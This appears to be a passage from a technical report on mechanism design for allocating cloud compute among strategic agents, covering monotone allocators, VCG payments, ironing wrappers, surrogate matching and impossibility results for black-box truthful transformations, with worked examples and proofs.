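An allocator that ranks jobs once and admits them in order has none of these dips. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham (2002), in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, proved this for any ranking in which a job's score depends only on its own size and report, and never falls as the report rises. The proof is short:

1. Raising one job's report can only move it up the list. The other jobs stay in the same order.
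2. The allocator treats every job ahead of the new position exactly as it did before.
3. At the new position, the allocator has therefore admitted only jobs that it had also admitted by the time it reached the old position. At least as much capacity is free, so if the job fitted before, it still fits.

The argument works for value, value per GPU and many other scores. It also works when the machines are all different and each job needs a particular set of them. For that harder problem, Lehmann and colleagues recommend scoring each job by its value divided by the square root of the number of machines it needs. With k machines, the result is always within a factor of √k of the optimum. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can do substantially better.

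The proof assumes that each agent wants one specific combination of items. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with two items, say two servers. Red values the first at $12. Green values either one alone at $10 and the pair at $30. If Green bids honestly, it offers $15 per server, outranks Red and gets both. It pays $12 for each and gains $6. If Green claims that the pair is worth only $23, or $11.50 per server, Red ranks first and takes the first server. Green then gets the second one free and gains $10. Lehmann and colleagues prove that no payment rule makes the ranking truthful for agents like Green, who want more than one combination.

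### What VCG payments do

A developer whose allocator fails the test, or whose agents have several private numbers, may turn to VCG payments, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. These charge each agent the welfare the others lose because it takes part. To find the charge, the developer runs the allocator without the agent, adds up the welfare the others would get, and subtracts the welfare they get when the agent is included. For a single item, this gives the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

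Write W₋ᵢ for the others' total reported value when agent i is absent. If the allocator chooses the plan o, agent i's utility is

vᵢ(o) − [W₋ᵢ − (the others' reported value for o)] = (total value of o) − W₋ᵢ

Agent i cannot influence W₋ᵢ, so it does best when the plan's total value, counted with its own true value and the others' reports, is as high as possible. An exact allocator maximizes the total reported value, which is this same total when the agent reports honestly. The argument does not depend on the agent having only one private number, so it also covers a client with a separate value for each type of machine.

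With an approximate allocator, the agent still wants the highest total, but an honest report may not produce it. In the running example, suppose A's job is worth $15. If A is honest, B's job runs, and A pays nothing and gets zero utility. If A reports $9, its job runs and it pays the $2 of value that B loses, which leaves A with a utility of $13. The lie raises total welfare from $2 to $15, an increase equal to A's gain.

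Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, point out that this holds generally. Under VCG payments, an agent's only reason to misreport is to help the allocator find a better plan, but the agent judges "better" by the others' reports, which may be false too. Nisan and Ronen illustrate the problem with a deliberately bad allocator that sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would like to bid just below Bob, and if she does, Bob would like to bid just below her. The best bid depends on what the others bid, and even Carol might get the item.

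VCG payments can also fail when the allocator is monotone. In the earlier example, three jobs compete for ten GPUs, and the ranking rule runs the $400 and $800 jobs but not the $500 job. Without the $400 job, the rule would run the other two, for a total of $1,300. With it, the other jobs yield only $800. VCG therefore charges the owner of the $400 job $500, so an honest agent loses $100 by taking part. The payment includes the loss from the allocator's mistake, since the best plan would have left out the $400 job. The truthful price for that job is $250. Lehmann and colleagues found the same failure in a smaller auction, where an honest bidder pays 11 for something it values at 10, although a truthful price of 9.5 exists.

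### The exception: allocators that are maximal in range

VCG payments do work with some suboptimal allocators, including those that are *maximal in range*. Such an allocator always picks the best plan from a set fixed before any reports arrive, though the set can leave out most possible plans. Because the allocator solves this smaller problem exactly, the argument for VCG payments still holds.

Nisan and Ronen's example is an allocator that always gives everything to the agent that values the whole lot most. It is fast and truthful, but with n agents it may achieve only 1/n of the best welfare. A better choice of plans can achieve much higher welfare. *Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Allocation of Electric Power* mentions a maximal-in-range method for knapsack problems that gets as close to the optimum as the developer likes in polynomial time, even if each bidder would accept several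 quantities.

The allocator in the running example is not maximal in range. It returns the plan "run A" when A reports $9, so that plan is in its range. When A reports $15, that plan would be worth $15, but the allocator returns a plan worth $2.

Nisan and Ronen also proved a converse for combinatorial auctions, in which agents may put any value on any bundle of items. If VCG payments make an allocator truthful there, it must be maximal in range, except possibly where two plans tie. Suppose that for some reports v, the allocator returns something worse than y, the best plan in its range, even though it returns y for other reports w. Starting from w, each agent in turn switches to a report that puts an enormous value on its own share of y. Each agent could still get y by keeping its old report, so a truthful mechanism must keep returning y. Then each agent in turn switches to its report in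 v. Plan y remains the best in the range, and each agent could still get it by keeping its exaggerated report. A truthful mechanism must therefore return y at v, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof requires that agents can report arbitrarily large values, and Nisan and Ronen leave open whether the result holds when values are capped. Where it applies, it rules out most ordinary heuristics. If a maximal-in-range allocator is not optimal, its range must leave out some possible division of the items. Suppose each agent wants exactly its share of that missing division and nothing else. The allocator then fails to give some agent an item that no one else wants. Greedy methods and local search don't usually behave like that, so VCG payments won't make them truthful. Nisan and Ronen prove a stronger result for many cost-minimization problems, where an allocator that is truthful with VCG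 payments either finds the optimum or is arbitrarily far from it on some inputs.

They suggest letting agents correct the allocator openly. In their *second-chance mechanism*, each agent reports its value and may also submit an appeal, which is a rule for producing another list of reports to try. The mechanism runs the allocator on the original list and on the lists from the appeals, compares the resulting plans using the original reports, and keeps the best. In the running example, A would report $15 and submit an appeal that changes its report to $9. On the revised list, the allocator would select A's job, and the mechanism would keep that plan because $15 is more than $2. If the agents are honest, welfare is at least as high as the allocator would have achieved alone.

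This is weaker than truthfulness. An agent that knows of a profitable lie can ask the mechanism to test it instead of telling it, so the agent knows of no reason to lie. The approach therefore depends on agents looking for the allocator's mistakes and sharing what they find.

### What a developer can check from outside

One dip is enough to prove failure, and in the running example two runs reveal it, with A at $9 and again at $15.

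Random tests can easily miss the dip. Suppose the developer knows only that A's reports lie between $0 and $1,000, and tries 100 of them at random with B fixed at $2. To see the dip, the developer needs at least one report between $2 and $10 and at least one between $10 and $20. The chance of getting both is about 35%. The dip also exists only if B reports between about $1.09 and $6. With B at $1, the developer could try every possible report from A and find nothing wrong. Lai and Parkes noticed that many of the dips in their search covered only a small range of values.

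Rare failures can also be hard to correct. In *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity*, Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2020) study a related problem, in which the quality of a program's solution should never fall when any of its d inputs rises. They prove that this can be hard to guarantee even for some programs that give a perfect solution on all but an exponentially small share of inputs. Random testing would almost certainly miss these failures, and any wrapper that guarantees monotonicity without an exponential number of runs, and returns only solutions it can be sure are feasible, loses almost all of the quality.

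A more limited check is practical if the developer repeats it each time the market clears. Lai and Parkes rerun the allocator for each winning agent, raising only that agent's report to each higher permitted level in turn. With 30 winners and 40 permitted levels, this takes at most 1,200 runs. If a winner would lose at any higher report, Lai and Parkes withdraw its allocation. The result is monotone because an agent wins only if it would also win at every higher report. The allocation remains feasible if the problem is downward-closed.

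The check reduces welfare. In the running example, it would refuse A at $9 because A loses at $15, and the cluster would run a job worth $2 instead of one worth $9, or nothing if the allocator didn't fill the gap. Lai and Parkes did much better by first changing the search so that small differences in reports affected fewer of its decisions. On ten hard auctions with 1,000 agents each, withdrawing allocations then reduced welfare by at most about one percentage point of the optimum, and the final plans beat Lehmann and colleagues' ranking in seven of the ten. But changing the search required access to the allocator's code, which a wrapper doesn't have.

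## Can a failing allocator be repaired when the distribution of demand is known?

If the agents are single-parameter and the developer will settle for Bayesian truthfulness, Hartline and Lucier's wrapper can repair any failing allocator with almost no loss of expected welfare. It only changes some of the reports before they reach the allocator.

The method adapts *ironing*, which Myerson devised for maximizing revenue. Where an agent's chance of winning falls as its report rises, ironing replaces the chances over an interval of reports with their average. The hard part is choosing the interval and averaging over it without affecting the other agents.

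### Ironing the two-job cluster

In the earlier example with a capped table, A's job needs the whole cluster and B's small job is worth $2. A wins if it reports between $2 and $10 or more than $20, and loses in between. Suppose the developer knows that B's value is always $2 and that A's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $30. The repair has four steps:

1. Plot A's chance of winning against its *quantile*, the share of the time that A's value is lower. A value of $9 has quantile 0.3. The chance is 0 up to quantile 1/15 ($2), 1 up to 1/3 ($10), 0 up to 2/3 ($20), and 1 from there on. If B's value varied, the plot would show an average over B's values.
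2. Plot the area under that graph from 0 up to each quantile. This cumulative curve stays at 0 until $2, climbs to 8/30 at $10, stays level until $20, and climbs to 18/30 at $30. For a monotone allocator it would never become less steep.
3. Pull a string tight underneath the cumulative curve, from one end to the other. Mathematicians call the result the *convex hull*. Here the string leaves the curve at $2 and rejoins it at $20, and the straight stretch in between has slope 4/9.
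4. When A's report arrives, pass it on unchanged if it lies outside that stretch. If it lies between $2 and $20, throw it away and draw a new one from the prior restricted to that interval.

The new report is equally likely to be anything from $2 to $20. A wins if the new report is below $10, so A's chance of winning is 8/18, or 4/9, wherever in the interval its true report was. Myerson's formula then gives the payments.

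| A's report | Chance of winning before | Chance after | Average payment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| below $2 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $2 to $10 | 1 | 4/9 | $0.89 |
| $10 to $20 | 0 | 4/9 | $0.89 |
| above $20 | 1 | 1 | $12 |

The 89 cents (8/9 of a dollar) is what A pays on average when it is charged $2 only if it wins. When its job was worth $25, A used to gain by reporting $9. Now it keeps $13 by reporting honestly and would keep only about $10.22 on average by reporting $9.

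### Why the repair works

A's new chance of winning is monotone because it is the slope of the string, and a string pulled tight from below can only get steeper from left to right.

The welfare argument takes one more step. Write G(q) for the cumulative curve and F(z) for the quantile of a value z. Then G(1) − G(F(z)) is the probability that A's value exceeds z and A wins. Adding these probabilities up over all z gives the expected value that A gets from the allocator:

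E[v·x(v)] = ∫ (G(1) − G(F(z))) dz

The string meets the curve at the right-hand end and never lies above it. Replacing the curve with the string leaves G(1) unchanged and never raises G(F(z)), so the integral cannot fall. In the example, A wins exactly as often as before, but more of its wins come when the job is worth a lot to it. The chance that A wins with a value above $10 rises from 33% to 48%, and A's expected value rises from $9.93 to $11.27.

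The third property is that repairing A's curve does not change the other agents' chances of running. The wrapper replaces any value of A's between $2 and $20 with another drawn from the same part of the prior. A's values fall in that range as often as the prior predicts, so the reports that reach the allocator have the same distribution as honest reports, and B's job still runs 40% of the time. The developer can therefore iron every agent's curve separately and then apply all the repairs at once.

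A simpler repair would be to treat every report between $2 and $20 as, say, $5. That would also flatten A's curve, and in this example it would raise welfare. But B's job would run only 7% of the time, and with more agents this change could create dips in curves that had none. The allocator might also perform badly on a distribution it wasn't designed for.

Total expected welfare, including B's, rises from $10.73 to $12.07, still below the maximum of $15.07. Ironing removes the incentive problem but only some of the allocator's mistakes.

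### What an average guarantee allows

When A's job is worth $9, the original allocator always runs it. The repaired allocator runs it 4 times in 9 and otherwise runs B's $2 job, so expected welfare drops from $9 to about $5.10. When A's job is worth $15, the original allocator runs B's job instead, and the repair raises expected welfare from $2 to about $7.80. The gains outweigh the losses only because values from $10 to $20 are common enough under the prior.

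A developer who chose an allocator for its worst-case guarantee may lose that guarantee by ironing it. Hartline and Lucier give an example in which two jobs could always run together. The first is worth 1 or 100, and the second is worth 10, 1,000 or 1,001, with each job's possible values equally likely. Their allocator always achieves at least 10/11 of the best welfare, but it runs the first job two times in three when it is worth 1 and one time in three when it is worth 100. Ironing must therefore redraw the first job's reported value every time. When the jobs are worth 100 and 10, the original allocator runs the first and gets 100 out of a possible 110. The repaired version runs one or the other with equal probability and gets 55 on average.

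Hartline and Lucier show that leaving agents to work around the allocator's faults themselves, instead of ironing, can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose thirty bidders compete for one item, and each values it at $1 million with probability 1/30 and otherwise at between nothing and a dollar. The allocator gives priority to reports of at most 1/900 of a dollar and otherwise picks the highest. If bidders are honest, such low reports are rare, and expected welfare is over $600,000. But strategic bidders will nearly all report 1/900 of a dollar, so the item will go to one of them more or less at random, and expected welfare will be about $33,000. This happens under any payment rule that charges losers nothing and never charges a winner more than its report. Ironing avoids this loss because the wrapper uses the prior to change the reports, while the agents stay honest.

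### When the developer can only take samples

The four steps assume that the developer can write down A's curve. In practice, a wrapper has to estimate the curve by drawing values from the prior and running the allocator on them. Hartline and Lucier scale values to between 0 and 1 and proceed as follows.

The wrapper first cuts the range of values into intervals, each wider than the last by a factor of 1 + ε, and redraws every report within its interval. This turns the curve into a staircase and loses little welfare, because a redrawn value is close to the original except near zero, where values contribute little to welfare. For each agent and each interval, the wrapper then runs the allocator on many random lists of reports and records how often the agent wins. Finally, it irons the estimated staircase.

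The estimates are never exact. Suppose an agent's true chance is 0.50 in one interval and 0.49 in the next, but the estimates from the samples are in the reverse order. The wrapper then does no ironing, and the dip of 0.01 remains. An agent could exploit the dip by lying, but a lie that lowers its report by $10 gains it at most 10 cents on average. The mechanism is *near-truthful*, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε on average by lying.

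For n agents, Hartline and Lucier put the running time of this near-truthful version at about n³/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a total welfare loss of at most ε. With thirty agents and a loss of 0.3, which is 1% of the maximum possible total welfare, n³/ε³ is a million. But the constants are large, and following the procedure exactly takes roughly 300 billion runs, or three or four days on a thousand processors if each run takes a millisecond. The sampling doesn't use the agents' reports, so the developer can do it in advance, but has to repeat it when the allocator or the prior changes. Using wider intervals and fewer samples would take much less computation but give a weaker guarantee.

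The wrapper goes from near-truthful to exactly Bayesian truthful by occasionally running a different rule that is monotone. With small probability δ, it ignores the allocator, picks one agent at random, and serves that agent with a probability that rises in equal steps from 0 in the lowest interval to 1 in the highest. This adds a small upward step to every agent's curve at each place where a dip could remain. If the steps are at least as large as the dips, the combined curve never falls.

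This is demanding when there are many agents. With thirty agents and twenty intervals, each step adds only δ/570 to an agent's chance. Covering dips of 0.01 would need a δ above 1, which is impossible. Covering dips of 0.0001 needs a δ of about 6%, but estimates a hundred times more precise take ten thousand times as many runs. Hartline and Lucier's bound for the exact version is therefore about n⁵/ε⁵.

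The extra rule must also produce feasible allocations. In a downward-closed problem, the wrapper can always serve one agent alone. In other problems, it reuses an allocation from sampling that included the agent. If sampling produced no such allocation, the agent hardly ever wins, and the wrapper can treat all of the agent's reports alike without losing much.

Hartline and Lucier's *Non-optimal Mechanism Design* (2015), which lists cloud computing among its applications, presents a conversion by this method that does not lower expected revenue either. The welfare proof depends on adding up the agents' values, so it does not carry over to goals such as minimizing the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes its work.

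### Agents with several private numbers

Ironing requires each agent's value to be a single number, so it doesn't work for a cloud client with a separate value for each kind of virtual machine. *Bayesian incentive compatibility via matchings* (Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, 2015) replaces ironing with a matching problem. An agent's *type* is its full list of private values. For each agent, the wrapper draws imaginary competitors, called *replicas*, from that agent's prior and hides the real type among them. It draws an equal number of stand-in reports, called *surrogates*, from the same prior. It then works out what each surrogate would get from the allocator on average, and pairs replicas with surrogates to maximize total value. The allocator receives the surrogate paired with the real type.

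For example, in the two-job cluster, suppose A's job is worth $25, its one imaginary competitor has a value of $6, and the two surrogates are reports of $8 and $15. The allocator would run A's job on a report of $8 but not on a report of $15. The best pairing gives the $8 surrogate to A, which has the higher value, so the wrapper submits $8 on A's behalf. A's job runs, and A pays $6, the value the competitor would have had from that surrogate. If A's job were worth $3, the competitor would get the $8 surrogate and A would get the $15 one, so A's job would not run and A would pay nothing.

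In effect, the wrapper submits the misreport that would have benefited the agent and charges the agent for it. The pairing is an exact optimum over a set that the agent's report cannot influence, so under VCG payments the agent does best by reporting truthfully. Each surrogate is equally likely to be paired with the real agent, so the reports the allocator receives still follow the prior. With enough replicas and surrogates, most types have a close match, which keeps welfare near its original level.

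The number of replicas needed depends on how many private numbers describe an agent, which is the dimension of its type. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* cites a bound from Hartline and colleagues under which keeping the loss within a tenth of an agent's highest possible value takes about 4,000 replicas when a type has roughly two dimensions, and 32 million when it has five. The number of agents matters much less, because the wrapper handles each agent separately.

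Bei and Huang (2010), in *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments*, independently found essentially the same method for priors over a short list of possible types. Their version is near-truthful, and it achieves about half the best possible welfare in auctions where a bundle is never worth more than its parts valued separately.

Exact truthfulness is harder here because the wrapper has to estimate each surrogate's value to the agent, and the agent may know that value more accurately. *Bernoulli Factories* has an example that is easy to adapt to the cloud client. Suppose the client values a small machine at 1, a medium one at 2 and a large one at 3. One surrogate always gets a medium machine. Another gets a small one 51% of the time and a large one 49% of the time, for an average value of 1.98. The client should get the first surrogate. But if the wrapper estimates the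 averages from a hundred samples, then more than a third of the time the samples contain more large machines than small ones, and it picks the second. The client can prevent this by claiming that large machines are worthless to it. Taking more samples makes the mistake rarer, but the client still has a reason to lie.

The remedy is to choose a surrogate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λw), where w is the surrogate's average value to the agent, instead of trying to find the best one. A large λ makes the best surrogate by far the most likely choice. Suitable payments make this rule exactly truthful, because the lottery maximizes the agent's expected value plus a bonus for randomness that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

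The wrapper can produce the right probabilities without computing w. It treats each surrogate as a coin whose chance of heads is w. To make a new coin whose chance of heads is e^(λ(w−1)), it draws a number K from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, flips the original coin K times, and counts the result as heads only if every flip was heads. Then it repeatedly picks a surrogate at random and flips its new coin until one comes up heads, and that surrogate wins. The winner has exactly the required distribution, although each flip of an original coin uses only one run of the allocator. A more elaborate version keeps the number of flips manageable when λ is large, and another procedure pairs all the replicas with surrogates in this way. The result is exactly Bayesian truthful even when types vary continuously, but the running time still grows steeply with the dimension of the types.

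*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea to revenue. Its method turns any near-truthful mechanism into an exactly Bayesian truthful one with only a small loss of revenue. The earlier method could reduce revenue to almost nothing, because it sometimes assigns agents to surrogates whose price exceeds the agents' value. The developer would have to compensate those agents and then pay others not to imitate them.

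### Why not remove every dip?

All these repairs make an agent's curve monotone only on average over its rivals, which is not enough for full truthfulness. Hartline and Lucier tried the natural extension, which is to hold the rivals' reports fixed, iron one agent's curve, then the next agent's, and go back whenever one repair disturbs another. The procedure ends with every curve looking monotone, but a different report can lead to a different sequence of repairs. In their two-agent example, the first agent's chance of winning falls from 47% in the run where it reports 1 to 46% in the run where it reports 2.

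Work by Gergatsouli and colleagues on programs whose solution quality should never fall as an input rises suggests how many runs a repair needs. For a single input, their method visits the possible values in random order and sets each output as close to the original as the outputs already fixed allow. Suppose the lower of two neighbouring values gives a quality of 0.8 and the higher gives 0.4. If the method visits the lower value first, both end at 0.8, and otherwise both end at 0.4. Each averages 0.6, the same as ironing would give. To answer for one value, the wrapper only has to follow the visits that close in on it, as in a binary search, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

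With d inputs, the procedure is repeated in each direction, and the number of runs grows as (log(d/ε))^d. For an expected loss of 1%, ignoring constants, that is about 28 runs for two inputs and 250 million for ten. This exponential growth is unavoidable for full monotonicity, but the number of runs is only polynomial in d if the developer requires just that quality rise with each input on average over the others. That average condition is close to what Bayesian truthfulness requires of an agent's curve.

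### If the prior is wrong

After the repair, A's incentive to report honestly depends on how often B sends each report. Suppose B reports $3 instead of the $2 the developer planned for. The exact method then applies only if A reports at most $9. A loses if it reports more than that, unless it reports more than $30. If A's job is worth $25 and it reports $25, it loses. If it reports $15 instead, the wrapper redraws the report between $2 and $20, and A wins if the new number is between $3 and $9. This happens one time in three, and A pays $2 when it wins, so lying gains it about $7.67 on average.

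B's report could differ from the plan because the developer's prior is wrong or because B is lying. Even with a correct prior and honest agents, it could differ if the agents' values are correlated. Suppose busy days push A's value above $20 and B's up to $3. When A has a $25 job, it then knows that B will report $3, whatever B's average is. Hartline and Lucier rule this out by assuming that values are independent. That is a strong assumption for AI agents whose principals serve the same customers or react to the same news.

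A mistake about A's own demand breaks the welfare guarantee but gives A no new reason to lie, because the wrapper still treats A's reports from $2 to $20 alike. If A's job is always worth $9, the repair loses 43% of the welfare every time. Other agents whose values vary may also face a distribution that their repairs were not designed for.

### If the agents supply the data

Hartline and Lucier expect busy online systems to have enough demand to estimate the prior. The obvious data for that estimate are past reports, which the agents themselves write.

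Ironing lets A misreport some values without losing anything under the current prior. Between $2 and $20, A gets the same chance and the same average payment whatever it reports, so it can report $9 every time its value is between $10 and $20. If the developer later re-estimates A's prior from this history, it will find no reports between $10 and $20, so every redraw will land between $2 and $10 and win. A then gets the cluster whenever its value exceeds $2, and the formula price is $2. Its average gain rises from $6.73 to $13.07 per round, while the developer's revenue from A falls from $4.53 to $1.87 and B's job runs 7% of the time instead of 40%. Total welfare rises in this example because the allocator was wrong to drop A, but a developer can't count on that.

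The mechanism is Bayesian truthful throughout, which means that, under a given prior, an agent maximizes its expected utility by reporting its true value. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent's choice of which prior to display. Deng, Guan and colleagues (2025) make this point about auctions designed for revenue in *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms*. They build on Tang and Zeng's finding that when buyers can commit to bidding as if their values came from a false distribution, Myerson's optimal auction earns no more than simple auctions that use no prior. *Budget-Constrained Auctions with Unassured Priors* (2022) likewise assumes that a seller facing strategic buyers never learns their true distribution.

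Deng and colleagues describe a mechanism in which buyers do best by reporting their distributions honestly. It starts with an auction that is truthful without any prior and adds an entry fee for each buyer, calculated only from the other buyers' reported distributions. A buyer whose expected gain is below the fee stays out. Since no buyer can influence its own fee, none gains by misreporting its distribution. The revenue guarantee is modest. With 32 buyers, it can be the smaller of 1/144 of the best possible welfare and twice what a second-price auction earns. They prove that no such mechanism can do better by more than a constant factor. More importantly for the developer, the method needs an auction that is already truthful, and a failing allocator cannot provide one.

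Two other recent designs are built for specific settings and do not repair an arbitrary allocator. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (2022) studies a system that learns agents' value distributions as it allocates, without charging them. An earlier black-box reduction for mechanisms without money does not apply there, because it needs the true distribution. *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (2026) analyzes a two-bidder auction in which each bidder has a private prior and a private cost of learning more, and neither gains by misreporting either one.

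A developer could also limit how much any one agent's reports affect the estimate. Deng and colleagues mention a pricing mechanism that does this with *differential privacy*, which adds enough noise that the result is nearly the same with or without any one participant's data. Limiting each participant's influence is easier when a seller learns one price from many similar buyers. Ironing redraws each agent's report from that agent's own distribution, so the most relevant data come from the agent with the most to gain by distorting them. If the developer uses data from similar agents instead, A can no longer shape its own prior, but any real difference between A and those agents changes the distribution of reports that the other agents face.

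## Why is there no general wrapper when demand is unknown?

Monotonicity links what an agent gets on one list of reports to what it gets on others. Ironing handles this by averaging over a known distribution. When the distribution is unknown, a wrapper has to keep allocations consistent across every list that might arrive, but it can run the heuristic on only a tiny share of them.

Hartline and Lucier asked whether a wrapper could still turn any approximate allocator for single-parameter agents into a fully truthful mechanism while worsening its approximation ratio by at most a constant factor. In *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design*, Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved that no polynomial-time wrapper can do this for worst-case ratios. Any such wrapper that always produces a mechanism that is truthful in expectation must worsen some allocator's worst-case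 ratio by a polynomial factor, meaning at least n^c for n agents and some fixed c above zero. If c were 1/4, a guarantee of half the best welfare would shrink to a twentieth with 10,000 agents. The theorem therefore rules out even a wrapper whose loss always grows only like log n. The same limits apply to universal truthfulness, which is stricter.

### Why the wrapper needs a plan it cannot find

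In the construction behind this theorem, as Suksompong describes it, each agent has one of two values, and the high value is n^(7/10) times the low one, or about 126 times with a thousand agents. Only three allocations are feasible, and the problem is not downward-closed, so the wrapper cannot take compute from one agent and leave the rest of the plan in place. A cluster could have constraints like this if jobs depended on each other's output and had to run in fixed groups.

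That rules out Lai and Parkes's repair, which withdraws some winners' allocations, because the remaining plan would be infeasible. The wrapper can only choose, perhaps by lottery, among complete plans that the allocator has returned.

The allocator may return a valuable plan on very few of the 2ⁿ possible lists. A wrapper that receives one of those lists finds the plan by running the allocator once, but if it receives a list that differs in a hundred reports, it has to guess which reports to change. Monotonicity connects the two lists through a series of single-report changes, so the wrapper may need the plan on the second list too, even though it has no realistic chance of finding it from there.

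### One proof in full

Suksompong proved a similar theorem in a setting that is easier for the wrapper. The wrapper can rely on the problem being downward-closed and can check whether particular plans are feasible. Each job is worth one of two amounts, say $1 or $10. Even so, no polynomial-time wrapper can be monotone and match the allocator's welfare on every list of reports.

In the proof with 400 agents, the allocator uses two main plans, C and D. It returns C on one special list and D on every other list.

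| | Agents 1–200 | Agents 201–300 | Agents 301–400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the special list | $10 | $10 | $1 |
| Agents that plan C serves | a secret group of 101 | none | all |
| Agents that plan D serves | none | all | all |

The proof picks the 101 secret agents at random. It also shuffles agents 251 to 400, so that no one can tell an agent's role from its number. The agent numbers below are from before the shuffle.

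1. On the special list, C is worth 101 × $10 + 100 × $1 = $1,110 and D is worth $1,100. The wrapper has to match the allocator, so it must return C. Agent 300 gets nothing.
2. Now lower agent 300's report to $1. It got nothing with a report of $10, so by monotonicity it must get nothing now. The allocator returns D on this list, for a welfare of $1,091. If the wrapper used D without agent 300, it would reach only $1,090. It must therefore still use C, or most of it, and so agent 299 gets nothing either.
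3. Lower agent 299's report. The same reasoning applies, and the wrapper must again use C. Continue down to agent 251.
4. After 50 changes, the allocator's plan D is worth $650, but the wrapper may not serve any of the 50 agents whose reports fell. Without them D is worth $600. The wrapper needs a part of C worth at least $650, which means serving at least 55 of the secret agents.

On this last list, the wrapper has two ways to find them. One is to propose plans and ask whether they are feasible. The chance that 50 agents picked from the first 200 all belong to the secret group is about 1 in 2 billion billion, and naming 55 is even harder. Smaller guesses don't help because the answer is always "yes", whoever is in the group. The proof makes a plan feasible whenever it serves at most 49 of the first 200 agents, whichever of the last 100 it also serves.

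The other way is to run the allocator on the special list. Starting from the last list, which contains 150 reports of $1, the wrapper would have to raise exactly the right 50 of them to $10. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 50 agents from 150, and every wrong choice returns D again. With a million attempts of each kind, the wrapper's chance of success is below one in a trillion. As the number of agents grows, the chance per attempt shrinks exponentially, while a polynomial-time wrapper can add attempts only polynomially. Guessing at random does no better, because the secret group was itself chosen at random.

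A wrapper could return D on the last list, as the allocator does, but then somewhere in the chain it must either give an agent more for a lower report or return too little welfare. The wrapper cannot detect the chain from the last list alone.

The theorem's requirements are strict, though. A wrapper that always returned D would be monotone, and it would lose less than 1% of the welfare on the special list and none elsewhere, a loss most developers would accept.

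### Settling for a fraction of the welfare

Suksompong therefore asks whether a wrapper can keep some constant fraction of the allocator's welfare on every list. No wrapper can do this if the high value is a fixed multiple of the low one.

The allocator in this proof normally serves a small group of high-value agents. On one special list, it instead serves a much larger group of low-value agents whose total value is many times higher. The wrapper has to serve a good part of the large group on that list. If one of those agents raises its report, it must still be served, so the wrapper cannot switch back to the small group, which excludes that agent. To keep enough welfare, the wrapper must also serve many others from the large group, and one of them can raise its report next. After enough of these steps, the wrapper still needs the allocator's plan for the special list, but it can no longer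 find which reports to lower to obtain that plan.

If high-value jobs are worth twice as much as low-value ones, this construction needs more than 64 million agents to rule out keeping 10% of the welfare. With fewer agents, always using the normal plan would keep at least 10%. A sharper construction might need fewer agents, but this proof gives no reason to expect such a large loss of welfare in a market with thirty.

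The same impossibility holds if the ratio of high to low grows with the number of agents, as long as it grows no faster than n^α for some α below 1. Once the ratio is at least proportional to n, Suksompong has a wrapper that works. Suppose thirty agents each have a job worth $1 or $100:

1. Run the allocator on the actual reports. If it serves at least one $100 job, keep all the $100 jobs it serves and drop the $1 jobs.
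2. Otherwise, try the 30 lists that differ in one report. If one of the resulting plans serves an agent that really reported $100, use that plan without its $1 jobs.
3. Otherwise, do the same with the 435 lists that differ in two reports.
4. If that fails too, use the allocator's original plan.

This takes at most 466 runs. Dropping the $1 jobs costs at most $29 and happens only when a $100 job runs, so the wrapper always keeps more than three quarters of the welfare. If the ratio is exactly n, it keeps at least half.

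To see why the result is monotone, suppose an agent wins when it reports $1. The wrapper must have reached step 4, so no list within two changes produced a plan that serves anyone who reported $100. If the agent now raises its report to $100, the old list is one change away from the new one. The allocator's plan for the old list serves this agent, so the wrapper will find a plan with a $100 job by step 2 at the latest. That plan comes from a list within two changes of the old one, so it cannot serve any of the other $100 agents. The $100 job it serves must therefore be this agent's.

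A modified version loses no expected welfare if every list of reports is equally likely and the high value is more than 2n times the low one. The method also extends to any fixed number of values, provided each is at least about n times the one below. But the search grows quickly. With three possible values, the wrapper may have to check lists up to five changes away, which means about five million runs for thirty agents.

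### Keeping only the worst-case guarantee

Developers often care more about an allocator's worst-case guarantee than about its welfare on each list, and welfare on one list can fall without weakening that guarantee. In the construction with the small and large groups, always using the normal plan loses most of the welfare on one list but leaves the worst-case ratio unchanged, because the original allocator was optimal on that list and already far from optimal on others.

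When all values lie within a fixed factor of each other, a simple wrapper can keep part of the guarantee. It runs the allocator once, as if every agent had reported the lowest possible value, and uses the resulting plan whatever the agents report. Because reports have no effect, no agent can gain by lying, but the wrapper also can't use them to decide whose job matters more. If jobs are worth either $5 or $10, this keeps at least half of the original ratio.

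For two possible values in a downward-closed problem, Suksompong's results come to this:

| High value divided by low value | Constant fraction of welfare on every list? | Constant fraction of the worst-case ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | impossible | possible |
| grows like n^α, with α between 0 and 1 | impossible | unknown |
| at least proportional to n | possible | possible |

Keeping the ratio in full is harder. Suksompong proves that when the high value is a fixed multiple of the low one, a wrapper cannot do it if it tries only lists close to the actual one and never asks about feasibility. The allocator in the proof serves the second half of the agents until noticeably more than half of all reports are high, and then switches to the first half. When the first half report high and the second half report low, the allocator serves the wrong half. This is already its worst case, so the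 wrapper must return the same plan in full to keep the ratio. If the served agents' reports are then raised one by one, monotonicity requires each of those agents to stay served. Eventually every nearby list is past the switch, and the wrapper can obtain only the plan that serves the first half, which leaves those agents out. Suksompong leaves open whether a wrapper that can try more distant lists could keep the ratio.

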